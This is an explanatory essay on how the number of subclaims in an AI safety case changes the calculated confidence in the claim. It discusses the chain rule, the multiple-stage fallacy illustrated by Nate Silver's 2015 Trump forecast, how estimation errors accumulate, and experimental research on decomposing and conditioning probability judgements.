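# How the number of subclaims changes the calculated confidence in a safety claim

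## Safety claims, subclaims and the arithmetic that joins them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers have begun to consider them for their most capable models. The argument splits a broad claim, such as "this AI model cannot help carry out a serious cyberattack", into subclaims that are easier to support with evidence. An assessor can then give each subclaim a probability and combine these into one probability for the broad claim. The result often falls when the assessor splits the claim into more subclaims, even though the model and the evidence about it have not changed. People who work with these figures disagree about whether to distrust the lower one or the higher one.

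### How a safety case divides its claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for cyberattacks. It is an inability argument, meaning a safety argument that an AI system lacks the capability to cause a given harm, with or without safeguards. A developer whose model does have the capability needs a different argument, for instance that safeguards will keep anyone from using that capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and as the likely basis of early safety cases for AI, but not as the main focus of safety cases in the long run.

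The broad claim in the cyber template is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. No test measures that directly, so Goemans and colleagues divide the claim into a subclaim about conventional attacks, which defenders know from experience, and a subclaim about novel attacks. They divide the conventional subclaim further by listing the ways a certain type of attacker could use the model against a certain type of target, picking test tasks that stand in for the skills involved, and choosing the test conditions. They end with a statement that a test result can support, for example that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so that subclaim rests mostly on monitoring after release and on procedures for responding to what the monitoring finds.

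The number of subclaims used to represent a claim is called its granularity, and it is largely the author's choice. One developer might leave "the model gives no serious help with conventional attacks" as a single subclaim, while another might write twenty, one for each pairing of attacker and target.

However finely a safety claim is divided, its subclaims must together imply it. They may fall short because the list of attacks has a gap, or because several risks that are each acceptable alone add up to one that is not. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby deal with this in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing safety cases, by attaching a sideclaim to a step of the argument. The sideclaim states the conditions under which the step holds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that a safety case could just as well list the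 sideclaim among its ordinary premises. The arithmetic below counts it as one more subclaim.

### What it means to be 90% confident

Confidence in a claim is an assessor's degree of belief that the claim is true, expressed as a probability. Doubt is one minus confidence, so 90% confidence leaves 10% doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that confidence is a subjective judgement, not a measurement like a failure rate, and that several assessors should preferably reach it together by a rational method.

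*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence in a safety claim to confidence in a weather forecast. If one in twenty of a forecaster's past predictions of sun turned out wrong, and that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in a prediction that tomorrow will be sunny. Similarly, if an assessor with good judgment holds many safety claims at 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them will be true. But a forecaster learns the next day whether each prediction was right, and can do this hundreds of times, while someone assessing whether a new AI model could help with a serious attack has hardly any comparable record to check against.

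Some claims contain a probability. For example, an assessor might have 80% confidence in the claim that "the chance of an attack costing more than a billion dollars is below 1%". The 1% is part of the claim, while the 80% is how strongly the assessor believes it. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. Two confidence figures are therefore comparable only if they concern the same claim, so in what follows the claim stays fixed while the number of subclaims varies.

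### Marginal probability, conditional probability and the chain rule

Subclaim A is that the model gives no serious help with conventional attacks, and subclaim B is that it gives no serious help with novel ones. Suppose an assessor, given all the evidence, considers 100 possibilities equally likely. A is true in 90 of them, and B is also true in 81 of those 90. B is true in only 2 of the 10 where A is false.

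The marginal probability of a subclaim is its probability without assuming that the others are true. B is true in 83 cases out of 100, so its marginal probability is 0.83. The conditional probability of a subclaim is its probability assuming that the earlier subclaims are true. A is true in 90 cases, and B is true in 81 of those, so the conditional probability of B given A is 81/90, or 0.90. If A is false, the testers probably failed to draw out everything the model can do, and then they have probably misjudged B as well. Assuming A is true makes that failure less likely, so the conditional probability is higher.

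Both subclaims are true in 81 cases. The chain rule gets there by multiplying the probability of the first by the conditional probability of the second, where the upright bar reads "given":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

Starting from B gives the same result, since 83/100 × 81/83 is also 0.81. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 0.90 × 0.83, or about 0.75, which contradicts the assessor's own count. That shortcut is correct only when the subclaims are independent, meaning that the truth of one leaves the probability of the other where it was. For a longer list the rule extends in the obvious way:

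P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a claim that a developer can withdraw a dangerous AI system within a week. The subclaims are that monitoring detects a novel attack within one day, that the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection, and that the developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds. Each later subclaim is worded to assume that the earlier ones came true, so an assessor who answers the question as worded automatically gives a conditional probability.

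Most subclaims are not worded this clearly, so it can be unclear whether the assessor's probability is conditional on the other subclaims being true. The same two researchers argued in an earlier paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), that the number is "really" conditional, because anyone assessing one part of a sound argument implicitly assumes that the rest is true. They may be right, but this is a claim about how assessors think, and it cannot be proved mathematically.

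### Why granularity makes no difference to a coherent assessor

An assessor is coherent if the probabilities given to the whole and to the parts obey the laws of probability. For such an assessor the number of subclaims has no effect on the answer, and the proof is short. By definition, the conditional probability of S₂ given S₁ is the probability of both divided by the probability of S₁. Suppose the claim C is true exactly when S₁, S₂ and S₃ are all true. Writing out the chain rule gives

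P(S₁) × [P(S₁ and S₂) / P(S₁)] × [P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) / P(S₁ and S₂)]

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃), which is P(C). The same cancellation works for any number of subclaims. Splitting a subclaim in two replaces its factor with two factors whose product equals the original.

If a coherent assessor is 90% confident in a claim, the conditional probabilities of its steps must multiply to 0.90, however many steps there are. With two equally secure steps, each needs a conditional probability of about 0.949, the square root of 0.90. With ten steps each needs about 0.990, and with a hundred about 0.999. The steps need not be equal (0.92 followed by 0.978 also works), but on average they must get closer to certainty as their number grows. A total doubt of 10%, shared among ten steps, leaves about 1% for each.

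Barrett and colleagues worked through a small fragment of the cyber safety case, with seven components that all had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each one. They expected such levels to be very hard to reach, and a full safety case has many more components.

The proof assumes that the claim is true exactly when all the subclaims are true. If the claim can be true even though a subclaim is false, the chain rule gives the probability that all the subclaims hold, which is lower than the probability of the claim. In the example with A and B, the model might help with some novel attack and the risk might still be acceptable, because defenders would respond in time. If the assessor gives that possibility a probability of 0.05, confidence in the claim is 0.81 + 0.05, or 0.86. A coherent assessor includes this extra probability and again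 gets the same answer for every split. But it is easy to forget, especially when the claim is split finely, because a very specific subclaim (a score on one set of tasks, say) can be false while the broad claim is true. Barrett and colleagues state that the calculations they tried treat the subclaims as both sufficient and necessary.

### When the whole and the parts disagree

Assessors' probabilities are not always coherent. For example, an assessor might give 0.90 to an unsplit claim, then split it into ten subclaims that together are equivalent to it and give each a conditional probability of 0.95. The product of those ten probabilities is about 0.60, so at least one of the eleven estimates has to change. The assessor could raise the subclaim probabilities to about 0.99, lower the probability of the whole claim to about 0.60, or adjust both to meet somewhere in between. Any of these would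 restore coherence, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

The problem is not peculiar to multiplying. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, who writes as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, gives the case of someone who puts 50% on their country going to war, 50% on war with Russia and 50% on war with China. These fit together only if the two wars always come as a pair. Otherwise the chance of war is higher than 50%, or one of the figures for a single country is too high, and it takes knowledge of Russia and China to say which. (Coherence is no guarantee of truth either. An assessor could give 0.90 to the whole, 0.99 to each of ten steps, and be badly wrong about all of it.)

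Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the complaint that the number of subclaims in a safety case is arbitrary. They are defending a rule that averages confidence in the subclaims rather than multiplying it, but their answer is general. Where an author has some freedom in how to split a claim, they argue, confidence in the subclaims "will vary appropriately" and the figure for the parent claim should not be distorted. This is true for a coherent assessor under any rule that suits the way the subclaims fit together. Most of the dispute is about whether people adjust their estimates by the right amount.

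One side holds that splitting a safety claim into subclaims spuriously lowers the calculated confidence. People rarely write down 0.99 because it sounds rash, and they drift towards middling values whether they are judging the whole claim or one part of it. An assessor who is cautious at every step ends up with a total that nobody would have given for the claim directly. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues more generally that listing enough stages drives the apparent probability of almost anything towards zero, including things that go on to happen. A sceptic with a motive will also be tempted to list more stages. In safety work the effect would penalise thoroughness. Barrett and colleagues observe that a case with more claims tends to come out with lower confidence, though it may simply be the more thorough one. On this view the assessor should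 trust the judgement of the whole, or raise the step estimates until they agree with it.

The other side holds that the unsplit judgement was overconfident and that splitting exposes it. An assessor who judges a large, uncertain claim as a whole has little to go on, and may rely more on a general impression than on thinking about the ways the claim could fail. jefftk defends splitting on roughly these grounds: it makes the estimator think through the steps, and it helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of judging a plan by how it goes when nothing goes wrong. Applied to a safety claim, the argument is that giving the whole claim 0.90 already commits the assessor to 0.99 for each of ten steps, so if the evidence does not support 0.99 for the steps, it never supported 0.90 for the claim. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend multiplying confidences as a general method,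 keep such calculations as a supplement, because a figure that is sensitive to weak or numerous subclaims can show where an argument needs further investigation.

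## How errors in each step accumulate

People who distrust step-by-step estimates often cite the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed the stages Trump would have to get through and multiplied his chances of passing each one. An assessor combines the subclaims of a safety case in the same way.

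### Six stages for Donald Trump

In his article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage. Arbital lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame", a possible fight at the party convention. Multiplying six probabilities of 0.50 gives 0.016, or about 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied a chance of about 74%. In early May, Trump won the Indiana primary and became the presumptive nominee, as On the Media's *FiveThirtyEight vs. the Data Detractors* (2016) recounts.

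*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver had already raised his estimate to 12 or 13% by early January. After Indiana he published a long review of the mistake, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* lists its main points. Silver thought most of the problem might be that his early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. History made Trump an underdog, but there were too few past races to justify a figure as low as 2%. Silver also noted that a single event is weak evidence about a probabilistic forecast, but he still concluded that his early numbers were overconfident. None of the listed points is about multiplying the stages together.

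A model might not have helped Silver. Morris notes that the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there was little data to build one on. Sam Wang, who publishes election forecasts at Princeton, objected to the review's revised starting estimate of 10 to 12%. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) argued that choosing such a figure after the event looks rigorous without being so. The arithmetic supports his suspicion of precise numbers here. Six stages give 12% if each has a probability of 0.70, and 1.6% if each has a probability of 0.50. General knowledge of politics does not easily settle which probability is right for a stage such as "heightened scrutiny", yet using one rather than the other for all six stages changes the answer about eightfold.

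Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, offer a check that needs no hindsight. Seventeen candidates entered the race, and each faced hurdles much like Trump's. If the same reasoning gives each one 2%, the total is about 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. An equal share would have been about 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls. The check is not conclusive, since Silver could have said that the other candidates had easier stages. But it uses the fact that somebody has to win, which is easy to forget when estimating one candidate's chances stage by stage. They also ask why Silver chose one half for each stage, and suggest that it may just be the number that appears in textbook examples. They think his main error was treating the stages as independent.

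The gap between Silver's 25% and the markets' 74% is less damaging to Silver than it looks, because some of it comes from new information. Market prices in March reflected how easily Trump had won and which rivals had dropped out, while Silver's figure assumed only that he had somehow got through the earlier stages. The gap is still large, and Yudkowsky based a general criticism on it.

### Yudkowsky's list of faults

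Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 Facebook post that he later allowed others to republish, gave the error its name. Yudkowsky is a writer on AI risk and on reasoning, and the Arbital entry is a later version of the same text. He describes the multiple-stage fallacy as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying, and ending up with a small answer. He lists these faults:

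- The estimator multiplies marginal probabilities where the chain rule calls for conditional ones.
- An estimator who does try to condition usually fails to update far enough on the imagined success of the earlier stages.
- There may be more than one way to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages can be skipped.
- People tend to give middling probabilities at every stage.
- A sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

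The last two would remain even if an estimator conditioned correctly and every stage were necessary. They concern the size of the probabilities people assign and the number of stages, so they bear directly on granularity.

Yudkowsky uses the markets' 74% to explain why estimates get pulled towards the middle. To reach that figure from the two remaining stages, a forecaster needed something like 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for winning the convention after that. He argues that without the market price, those estimates would have sounded rash. Anyone who has read the research on overconfidence knows that events people call 90% probable tend to happen less often than that, and so will lower the estimate. That correction is sound for a single judgement, but someone who makes it at every stage of a long list applies the same discount repeatedly.

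Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in experiments that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among whatever events the question lists. They suggest that the typical assessor starts by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjusts too little. A step in a safety argument usually has two possibilities, that the subclaim is true or that it is false, so an equal split gives each 50%. If the effect carries over to such questions, each added step brings another estimate that is pulled towards 50%. The pull could be much smaller for trained assessors with good evidence.

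Catch-all categories can make the accumulated error worse. Yudkowsky's harshest example was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In his reply, jefftk accepts that an estimator has to handle middling numbers deliberately. He also admits that his first attempt contained so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons. Each entry looked modest by itself, and he noticed the unintended total only afterwards. A safety case with a line for "unforeseen problems" under each branch could go wrong in the same way.

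### What a ceiling of 95% does

Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence in a safety claim, and an assessor splits the claim into n equally secure steps. The correct conditional probability for each step is the nth root of 0.90, but the assessor won't assign any step a probability above 0.95.

| Number of steps | Right probability for each step | Probability the assessor writes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
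| 2 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

With two steps, the ceiling causes no error because neither step needs a confidence above 0.95. With twenty steps, an assessor who is never off by more than five percentage points on any step ends up with a confidence in the claim that is 54 points too low.

With a higher ceiling, the problem appears only at a larger number of steps. An assessor willing to assign 0.99 to each step can split the same claim into ten steps without distortion, but the product falls to 0.82 with twenty steps and 0.37 with a hundred. For each ceiling, there is therefore a number of steps beyond which the product reflects the assessor's habits more than the evidence.

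The table assumes that 0.90 is right, but in a real assessment nobody knows that. One sign of a ceiling is that the step figures stay the same when an assessor divides a subclaim. Suppose an assessor gives a subclaim 0.95, then divides it in two and gives each half 0.95. The combined confidence is now about 0.90. If dividing the subclaim revealed no new reason for doubt, the assessor is choosing 0.95 out of habit.

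This error has different consequences in an election forecast and in a safety case. Silver's estimates of 50% for each step look modest, but multiplied together they implied 98% confidence that Trump would lose. Business Insider reports that Silver came to see the forecast this way and said he had made the mistake he once accused other experts of making. In a safety case, the product is the confidence that the system is safe, so a product that is too low errs towards caution. That is the better error, but a developer who keeps getting 36% for well-supported claims may stop doing the calculation.

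### Lists that are too long or too short

An estimator who wants a low answer can get one by dividing a claim into more subclaims, without falsifying any number. For example, splitting "the model gives no serious help with finding vulnerabilities" into a separate subclaim for each type of software looks diligent, but each split can lower the calculated confidence further because the confidence assigned to each subclaim is capped below 100%.

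Conversely, a developer who wants to release a model may be tempted to leave out steps, which has the same effect as giving them a probability of one. For example, a safety case might not state that the developer will release the same model the testers examined, or that the software that graded the tests worked. The calculation then omits any doubt about those claims, so the result is too high.

jefftk says that he was not a motivated sceptic, and describes a precaution. He set the probability at which he would sign up for cryonics before he built his estimate, and would have signed up if the number had come out above it. A safety assessor can do the same by fixing the required confidence in advance. This stops people from moving the threshold once they have seen the answer. It does nothing about the length of the list, because someone who knows the threshold can still choose how finely to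 divide the claim.

### Constant errors and random errors

The table is a special case of a general rule about products. Let pᵢ be the probability that the evidence supports for step i, given the earlier steps, and let qᵢ be the probability that the assessor writes down. Let P be the product of all the p's and Q the product of all the q's. Define the error in step i as eᵢ = ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm. An error of −0.05 means that the written figure is about 5% too low in proportion. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

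ln(Q/P) = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The size of this sum grows faster with n if the errors are constant than if they are random and independent. If every step is too low by the same amount b, the sum is −nb, and Q = P × e^(−nb). If the errors are independent and random, with an average of zero and a typical size s, some of them cancel, and the typical size of the sum is s√n.

A bias too small to notice in a short argument can become the larger error in a long one. Suppose each step has a constant bias of 0.01 and a random error of 0.05. With four steps, the bias totals 0.04 and the random part is about 0.10, so the random part matters more. They are equal at 25 steps. At 100 steps, the random part is 0.5 and the bias is 1.0, which by itself multiplies the calculated confidence by 0.37.

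Random errors can cancel, which helps to explain why splitting also works well for estimating unknown quantities. *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* reviews earlier experiments in which people estimated quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. Breaking the quantity into factors and multiplying them usually made the estimates more accurate, and seemed to help most when people were very unsure of the total. A direct guess at such a total can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but if some factors are guessed too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel.

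An assessor has little room to overestimate a probability close to one. If the correct probability is 0.995, the estimate can be too high by at most 0.005 but can easily be too low by 0.05. An assessor whose errors are around five percentage points will therefore underestimate such probabilities on average, even if the errors seem impartial.

Errors also cancel less when they have a common cause. For example, the same team may judge every step in a safety case, relying on the same view of how well its tests worked. If the errors in each pair of steps have a correlation of 0.2, the combined random error over twenty steps is more than twice what it would be with independent errors. On longer lists, it grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. If the assessor makes the same mistake in every step, none of the errors cancel.

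### When splitting does no harm

When a probability is close to one, its logarithm is roughly minus the doubt, where doubt is one minus the probability. The total error is then roughly the sum, over all steps, of the correct doubt minus the assigned doubt. Each of n equal steps should have about 1/n of the claim's total doubt.

Consider an assessor who always doubles the right doubt. For a claim that deserves 0.90, this assessor writes 0.80 without splitting, and gets 0.81 with either ten or twenty steps. That is wrong, but the number of steps has almost nothing to do with it, because each error shrinks along with the doubt. The assessor with the ceiling of 0.95 does something else. At twenty steps the right doubt is about 0.5% and the written doubt is 5%, ten times too large. So splitting is harmless only if the error in each step falls at least as fast as the doubt in each step, that is,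 in proportion to 1/n. (Independent random errors can fall more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of n.)

This condition is hard to meet for a judgement made without measurements, because the assessor must tell a doubt of 0.5% from one of 1%, and make even finer distinctions as the list grows. It is easier to meet where there are counts. jefftk defends step-by-step estimates by pointing to conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of people get through each step towards, say, a purchase. He reports that these estimates are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall rate. If 990 of 1,000 visitors get past a page, the analyst can reasonably write 0.99. Few subclaims in a safety case come with such counts.

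### Small doubts that disappear

Errors can also make the calculated confidence too high. Suppose a claim has twenty steps, each with a true conditional probability of 0.98. Confidence in the claim should be 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 0.67. An assessor who rounds each 0.98 up to 1 gets 1.00 instead, and so misses a one-in-three chance that the claim fails by ignoring only a 2% doubt at each step.

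Rounding the probability of each step can make the calculated confidence too high or too low. If every probability is rounded to the nearest five points, 0.98 becomes 1.00 and 0.97 becomes 0.95, so a one-point difference becomes a five-point difference. Over twenty steps of 0.98, rounding raises the calculated confidence from 0.67 to 1.00. Over twenty steps of 0.97, it lowers the calculated confidence from 0.54 to 0.36.

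Measurement does not remove this risk when there are few tests. *How Errors in Component Reliability Affect System Reliability* studies systems assessed from tests of their components. Where every component has to work, errors in the component estimates make the system look more reliable than it is, and the overstatement grows with the number of components, k. The estimate converges to the true value only if k²/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of tests behind a component estimate. One would expect this condition if a single estimate is used for all the components, because its error, proportional in size to 1/√n, then enters the sum k times.

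For example, a system might need twenty identical components to work, each 98% reliable. If engineers test this type of component 50 times and apply the result to all twenty, they have a 36% chance of seeing no failures and calculating a system reliability of 1.00. One failure in the 50 tests gives the right answer, 0.67, and two give 0.44. The average over all possible results is about 0.72, which is somewhat too high, but the frequent perfect scores are a more serious problem. With k = 20 components, k² is 400, far more than the 50 tests. A perfect record on a modest number of tests is weak evidence that a long chain is 100% reliable.

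### How many pieces are best

If too many steps can distort an estimate and an unsplit judgement can be poor, there may be a best number in between. Decision analysts have studied that question, though mostly for a different kind of split. They divide by cases and take a weighted average. An assessor might consider whether the testers drew out everything the model can do, give that a probability of 0.80, and judge the safety claim 95% probable if they did and 70% probable if they did not. The overall confidence is

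0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

An average lies between the lowest and highest figures in it, here 0.70 and 0.95, so adding cases cannot push it towards zero the way adding steps to a product can.

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) used a model from psychological measurement theory to derive an expression for the random error in a combined estimate from the characteristics of the separate judgements. They then compared this error with that of a direct judgement. The model covers only random error, so it does not account for a bias that all the separate judgements share.

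An experiment in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) supports the idea that averaging helps. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by using a related event to split each question into cases. They answered again later to test their consistency. The estimates by cases were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones. The researchers think this is because combining the pieces reduces random error and makes the answers less extreme. Less extreme answers are more accurate when people are overconfident, as students may well be about general knowledge questions, but they could be less accurate when the right answer is 0.99.

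A simplified model shows where a best number can come from. Suppose an assessor uses n equally probable cases. The estimate for each case has an independent random error of size σ, the probability given to each case has an error of size τ, and the right answers for the cases differ from one another by a typical amount d. Then, roughly,

variance of the combined estimate = σ²/n + nτ²d²

The first term falls as n grows because the errors within cases average out, while the second rises because there are more case probabilities to get wrong. The sum is smallest when n = σ/(τd). With σ = 0.10, τ = 0.04 and d = 0.25, the best number of cases is ten, and the typical error is about 0.045, compared with 0.10 for a single judgement. With forty cases, the typical error rises to about 0.065.

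But the calculation for forty cases is suspect, because the average case then has a probability of 0.025, and errors of 0.04 in both directions would put many of the probabilities below zero. Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, raise this kind of objection to earlier analyses, which kept the precision of the judgements and the informativeness of the split fixed for any number of cases. They call that assumption unreasonable, and for some of the quantities mathematically impossible. When they let these quantities change with the number of cases, they found that splitting never helps, always helps, or helps only near a best number, depending on how the quantities change. They concentrate on small numbers of cases, which they expect to matter most in practice. Their work gives no general best number, since the answer depends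 on how fast the assessor's errors shrink as the pieces get smaller.

The choice of cases matters too. *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (1998) compares dividing a question into cases to stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides the population into groups of similar people. The comparison holds when the assessor knows the probabilities of the cases fairly precisely, so a good division makes the answer easier to predict within each case. For a safety claim, dividing by whether the tests were thorough does this.

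Errors also do little harm in weighted sums. In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992), people rated six hypothetical jobs, once as a whole and then on longer lists of attributes, up to twelve, and repeated the exercise two weeks later. Their scores were more consistent when they used more attributes, though each added attribute helped less. Their rankings of the jobs did not become significantly more consistent. None of this carries over to a chain of steps that must all hold, because errors add up in a product, whereas a sum with fixed weights divides each error by the number of pieces.

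An assessor can honestly distinguish a probability from certainty only up to some ceiling, so such a chain should not be split into steps that need probabilities above it. For a claim that deserves 0.90, this gives a rough limit of two equal steps if the ceiling is 0.95, and ten if it is 0.99. A safety case can still divide its claims further to attach evidence to them, provided the assessor assigns probabilities only to the larger pieces.

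## Whether conditional estimates solve the problem

The obvious remedy for these errors is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones came true, as the chain rule requires. This removes the errors entirely if the claim needs every step and the estimates are accurate. However, people have trouble making accurate estimates of this kind, and some conclusions do not need every step.

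### What conditioning repairs

A large jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally probable. Someone draws 100 beans. If the first is blue, the other 99 must be too, so their conditional probabilities are all 1 and the chain rule gives 1/3 for 100 blue beans. Multiplying the marginal probabilities of 1/3 instead gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. An estimator who sees the connection but raises the probability for each later bean only halfway to 1, from 1/3 to 2/3, still gets about 10⁻¹⁸.

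In a capability argument, the quality of the testing can play the part of the jar's colour. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no serious help with cyberattacks and splits this into four subclaims, one for each kind of attack. An assessor gives a probability of 0.9 that the testing was sound, meaning that the testers drew out what the model can do. If it was sound, each subclaim holds with probability 0.98, independently of the others. If it was not, each holds with probability 0.4, again independently. (The figures are invented.) The marginal probability of each subclaim is

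0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.922

Multiplying four of these gives 0.72. The right probability that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.98⁴ + 0.1 × 0.4⁴ = 0.83

The chain rule arrives at the same figure by steps, because each true subclaim makes it more probable that the testing was sound.

| Subclaim | Probability that the testing was sound, given the earlier subclaims | Conditional probability of the subclaim | Product so far |
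|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| 2 | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.969 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.833 |

The doubt in a subclaim falls from 7.8% to 2.4% between the first row and the last, so the updates are larger than they look. An assessor who moves only halfway from 0.922 to the correct figure at each step calculates an overall confidence of 0.78, which removes about half of the error.

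An assessor can change the number of subclaims without changing the claim. For example, the assessor could split the whole claim into equally secure subclaims that are independent of one another for any given quality of testing.

| Number of subclaims | Marginals multiplied | Updating halfway | Right conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
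| 8 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Very many | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Ignoring conditional probabilities lowers the calculated confidence here, but the loss levels off as subclaims are added, because narrower subclaims are more likely to be true and this assessor gives them higher marginal probabilities. In the jelly bean example, the result does fall towards zero. Each bean's colour is exactly as doubtful as the colour of the whole jar, so more beans add no new doubt, but multiplying their marginal probabilities lowers the result each time. Subclaims that rest on a single test of a model may behave much like the beans.

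### The case for continuing to multiply

Yudkowsky concluded from the multiple-stage fallacy that people should avoid multiple-stage reasoning. In a passage that Arbital quotes, he says that he has never used it and calls it "a doomed methodology".

The usual reply is that the chain rule is a theorem, so if the product is wrong, either at least one of the estimates is wrong or the outcome did not require every step. On this view, the error is not in the multiplication, and the estimator should correct the estimates.

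A long chain of subclaims can also have a high probability. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* (2004), part of a dispute about religious belief, the philosopher Richard Swinburne imagines drawing 90 of 100 widgets at random and finding that all 90 are red. He thinks 0.9 is a reasonable probability that the other ten are red too. That figure is the product of ten conditional probabilities, one for each remaining widget, so they must average more than 0.98.

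A simple model gives almost exactly his number. If every count of red widgets from 0 to 100 was equally probable at the start, the 91st widget has a 91/92 probability of being red, the 92nd has 92/93 if the 91st was red, and so on up to 100/101. The product of these ten probabilities is 91/101, or about 0.90. In this model, an estimate of 0.989 for the 91st widget requires no boldness, because it follows from the 90 widgets in the sample.

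Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct result, but this does not help an assessor who cannot estimate them accurately. Yudkowsky's advice makes most sense as a prediction that people will fail to do this, and arithmetic cannot test that prediction. Defenders of the method need either evidence that people estimate conditional probabilities well or a way of asking for them that makes them easier to estimate.

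One such way is to name the common cause and put it first. In the capability example, the assessor can make "the testing was sound" a subclaim with probability 0.9 and then judge the other four on that assumption, at 0.98 each. The product is 0.9 × 0.98⁴, or 0.83, which leaves out a 0.003 chance that the testing was unsound and all four subclaims held anyway. The assessor no longer has to work out how much to infer about the tests from the truth of three subclaims. In Assurance 2.0, the subclaim about the testing could be stated as a sideclaim.

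Naming the assumption also guards against the opposite error. An assessor who assumes the testing is sound without saying so will write 0.98 for all four subclaims and report 0.92, which leaves out the 10% doubt about the testing. This could easily happen if, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, people who judge one part of an argument implicitly assume that the rest is sound. The assumption that the testing is sound needs its own probability. Naming common causes also doesn't account for those that nobody has thought of.

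### Supposing something and learning it

Yudkowsky lists updating too little on an imagined success as one fault. Arbital suggests that when Silver judged whether Trump could collect enough delegates, he was probably picturing the candidate of August 2015 rather than one who had already won the early primaries. The entry gives no experimental evidence for this, only a guess that the mechanism is a sort of hindsight bias in reverse.

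In theory, the probability that a person gives to A while supposing that B is true should equal the probability they would give to A after learning only that B is true. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared the two in three experiments with Princeton undergraduates.

The experiment closest to a forecast was about the 1992 presidential election. Students in the learning group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one swing state, then gave the probability of the same result in another. Students in the supposing group got the same pairs of states but were only asked to imagine the first result. A control group judged the second state with no mention of the first. Each group had 20 students, who made five judgements each.

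The learners gave an average probability of 0.64, the supposers 0.53, and the control group, who had heard nothing about the first state, 0.51. The two results matched in 60% of the pairs of states that the researchers used, so the learners were about right on average. The 0.02 difference between the supposers and the control group is well within chance, and the supposers' accuracy score was what they would have got by answering 0.5 every time.

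These supposers moved their estimates about a sixth as far as the learners did. If an assessor of the four cyber subclaims likewise moved only a sixth as far as they should, the product would be 0.74, barely higher than the 0.72 from multiplying marginals. The comparison is rough because it applies a ratio from a small group of students to a professional judging a model.

In the same researchers' other two experiments, students saw 20 cards, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. They then drew a card and judged one half of it, after either seeing the other half or supposing what it showed. Again the supposers were less accurate, with an average error of 0.16 against 0.09 in the first of these experiments and 0.21 against 0.13 in the second. But the two groups' average probabilities were nearly the same. The supposers' answers were more extreme than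 the learners' with one set of decks and less extreme with the other. Supposing made people less accurate in all three experiments, but it clearly made them update too little only in the election experiment.

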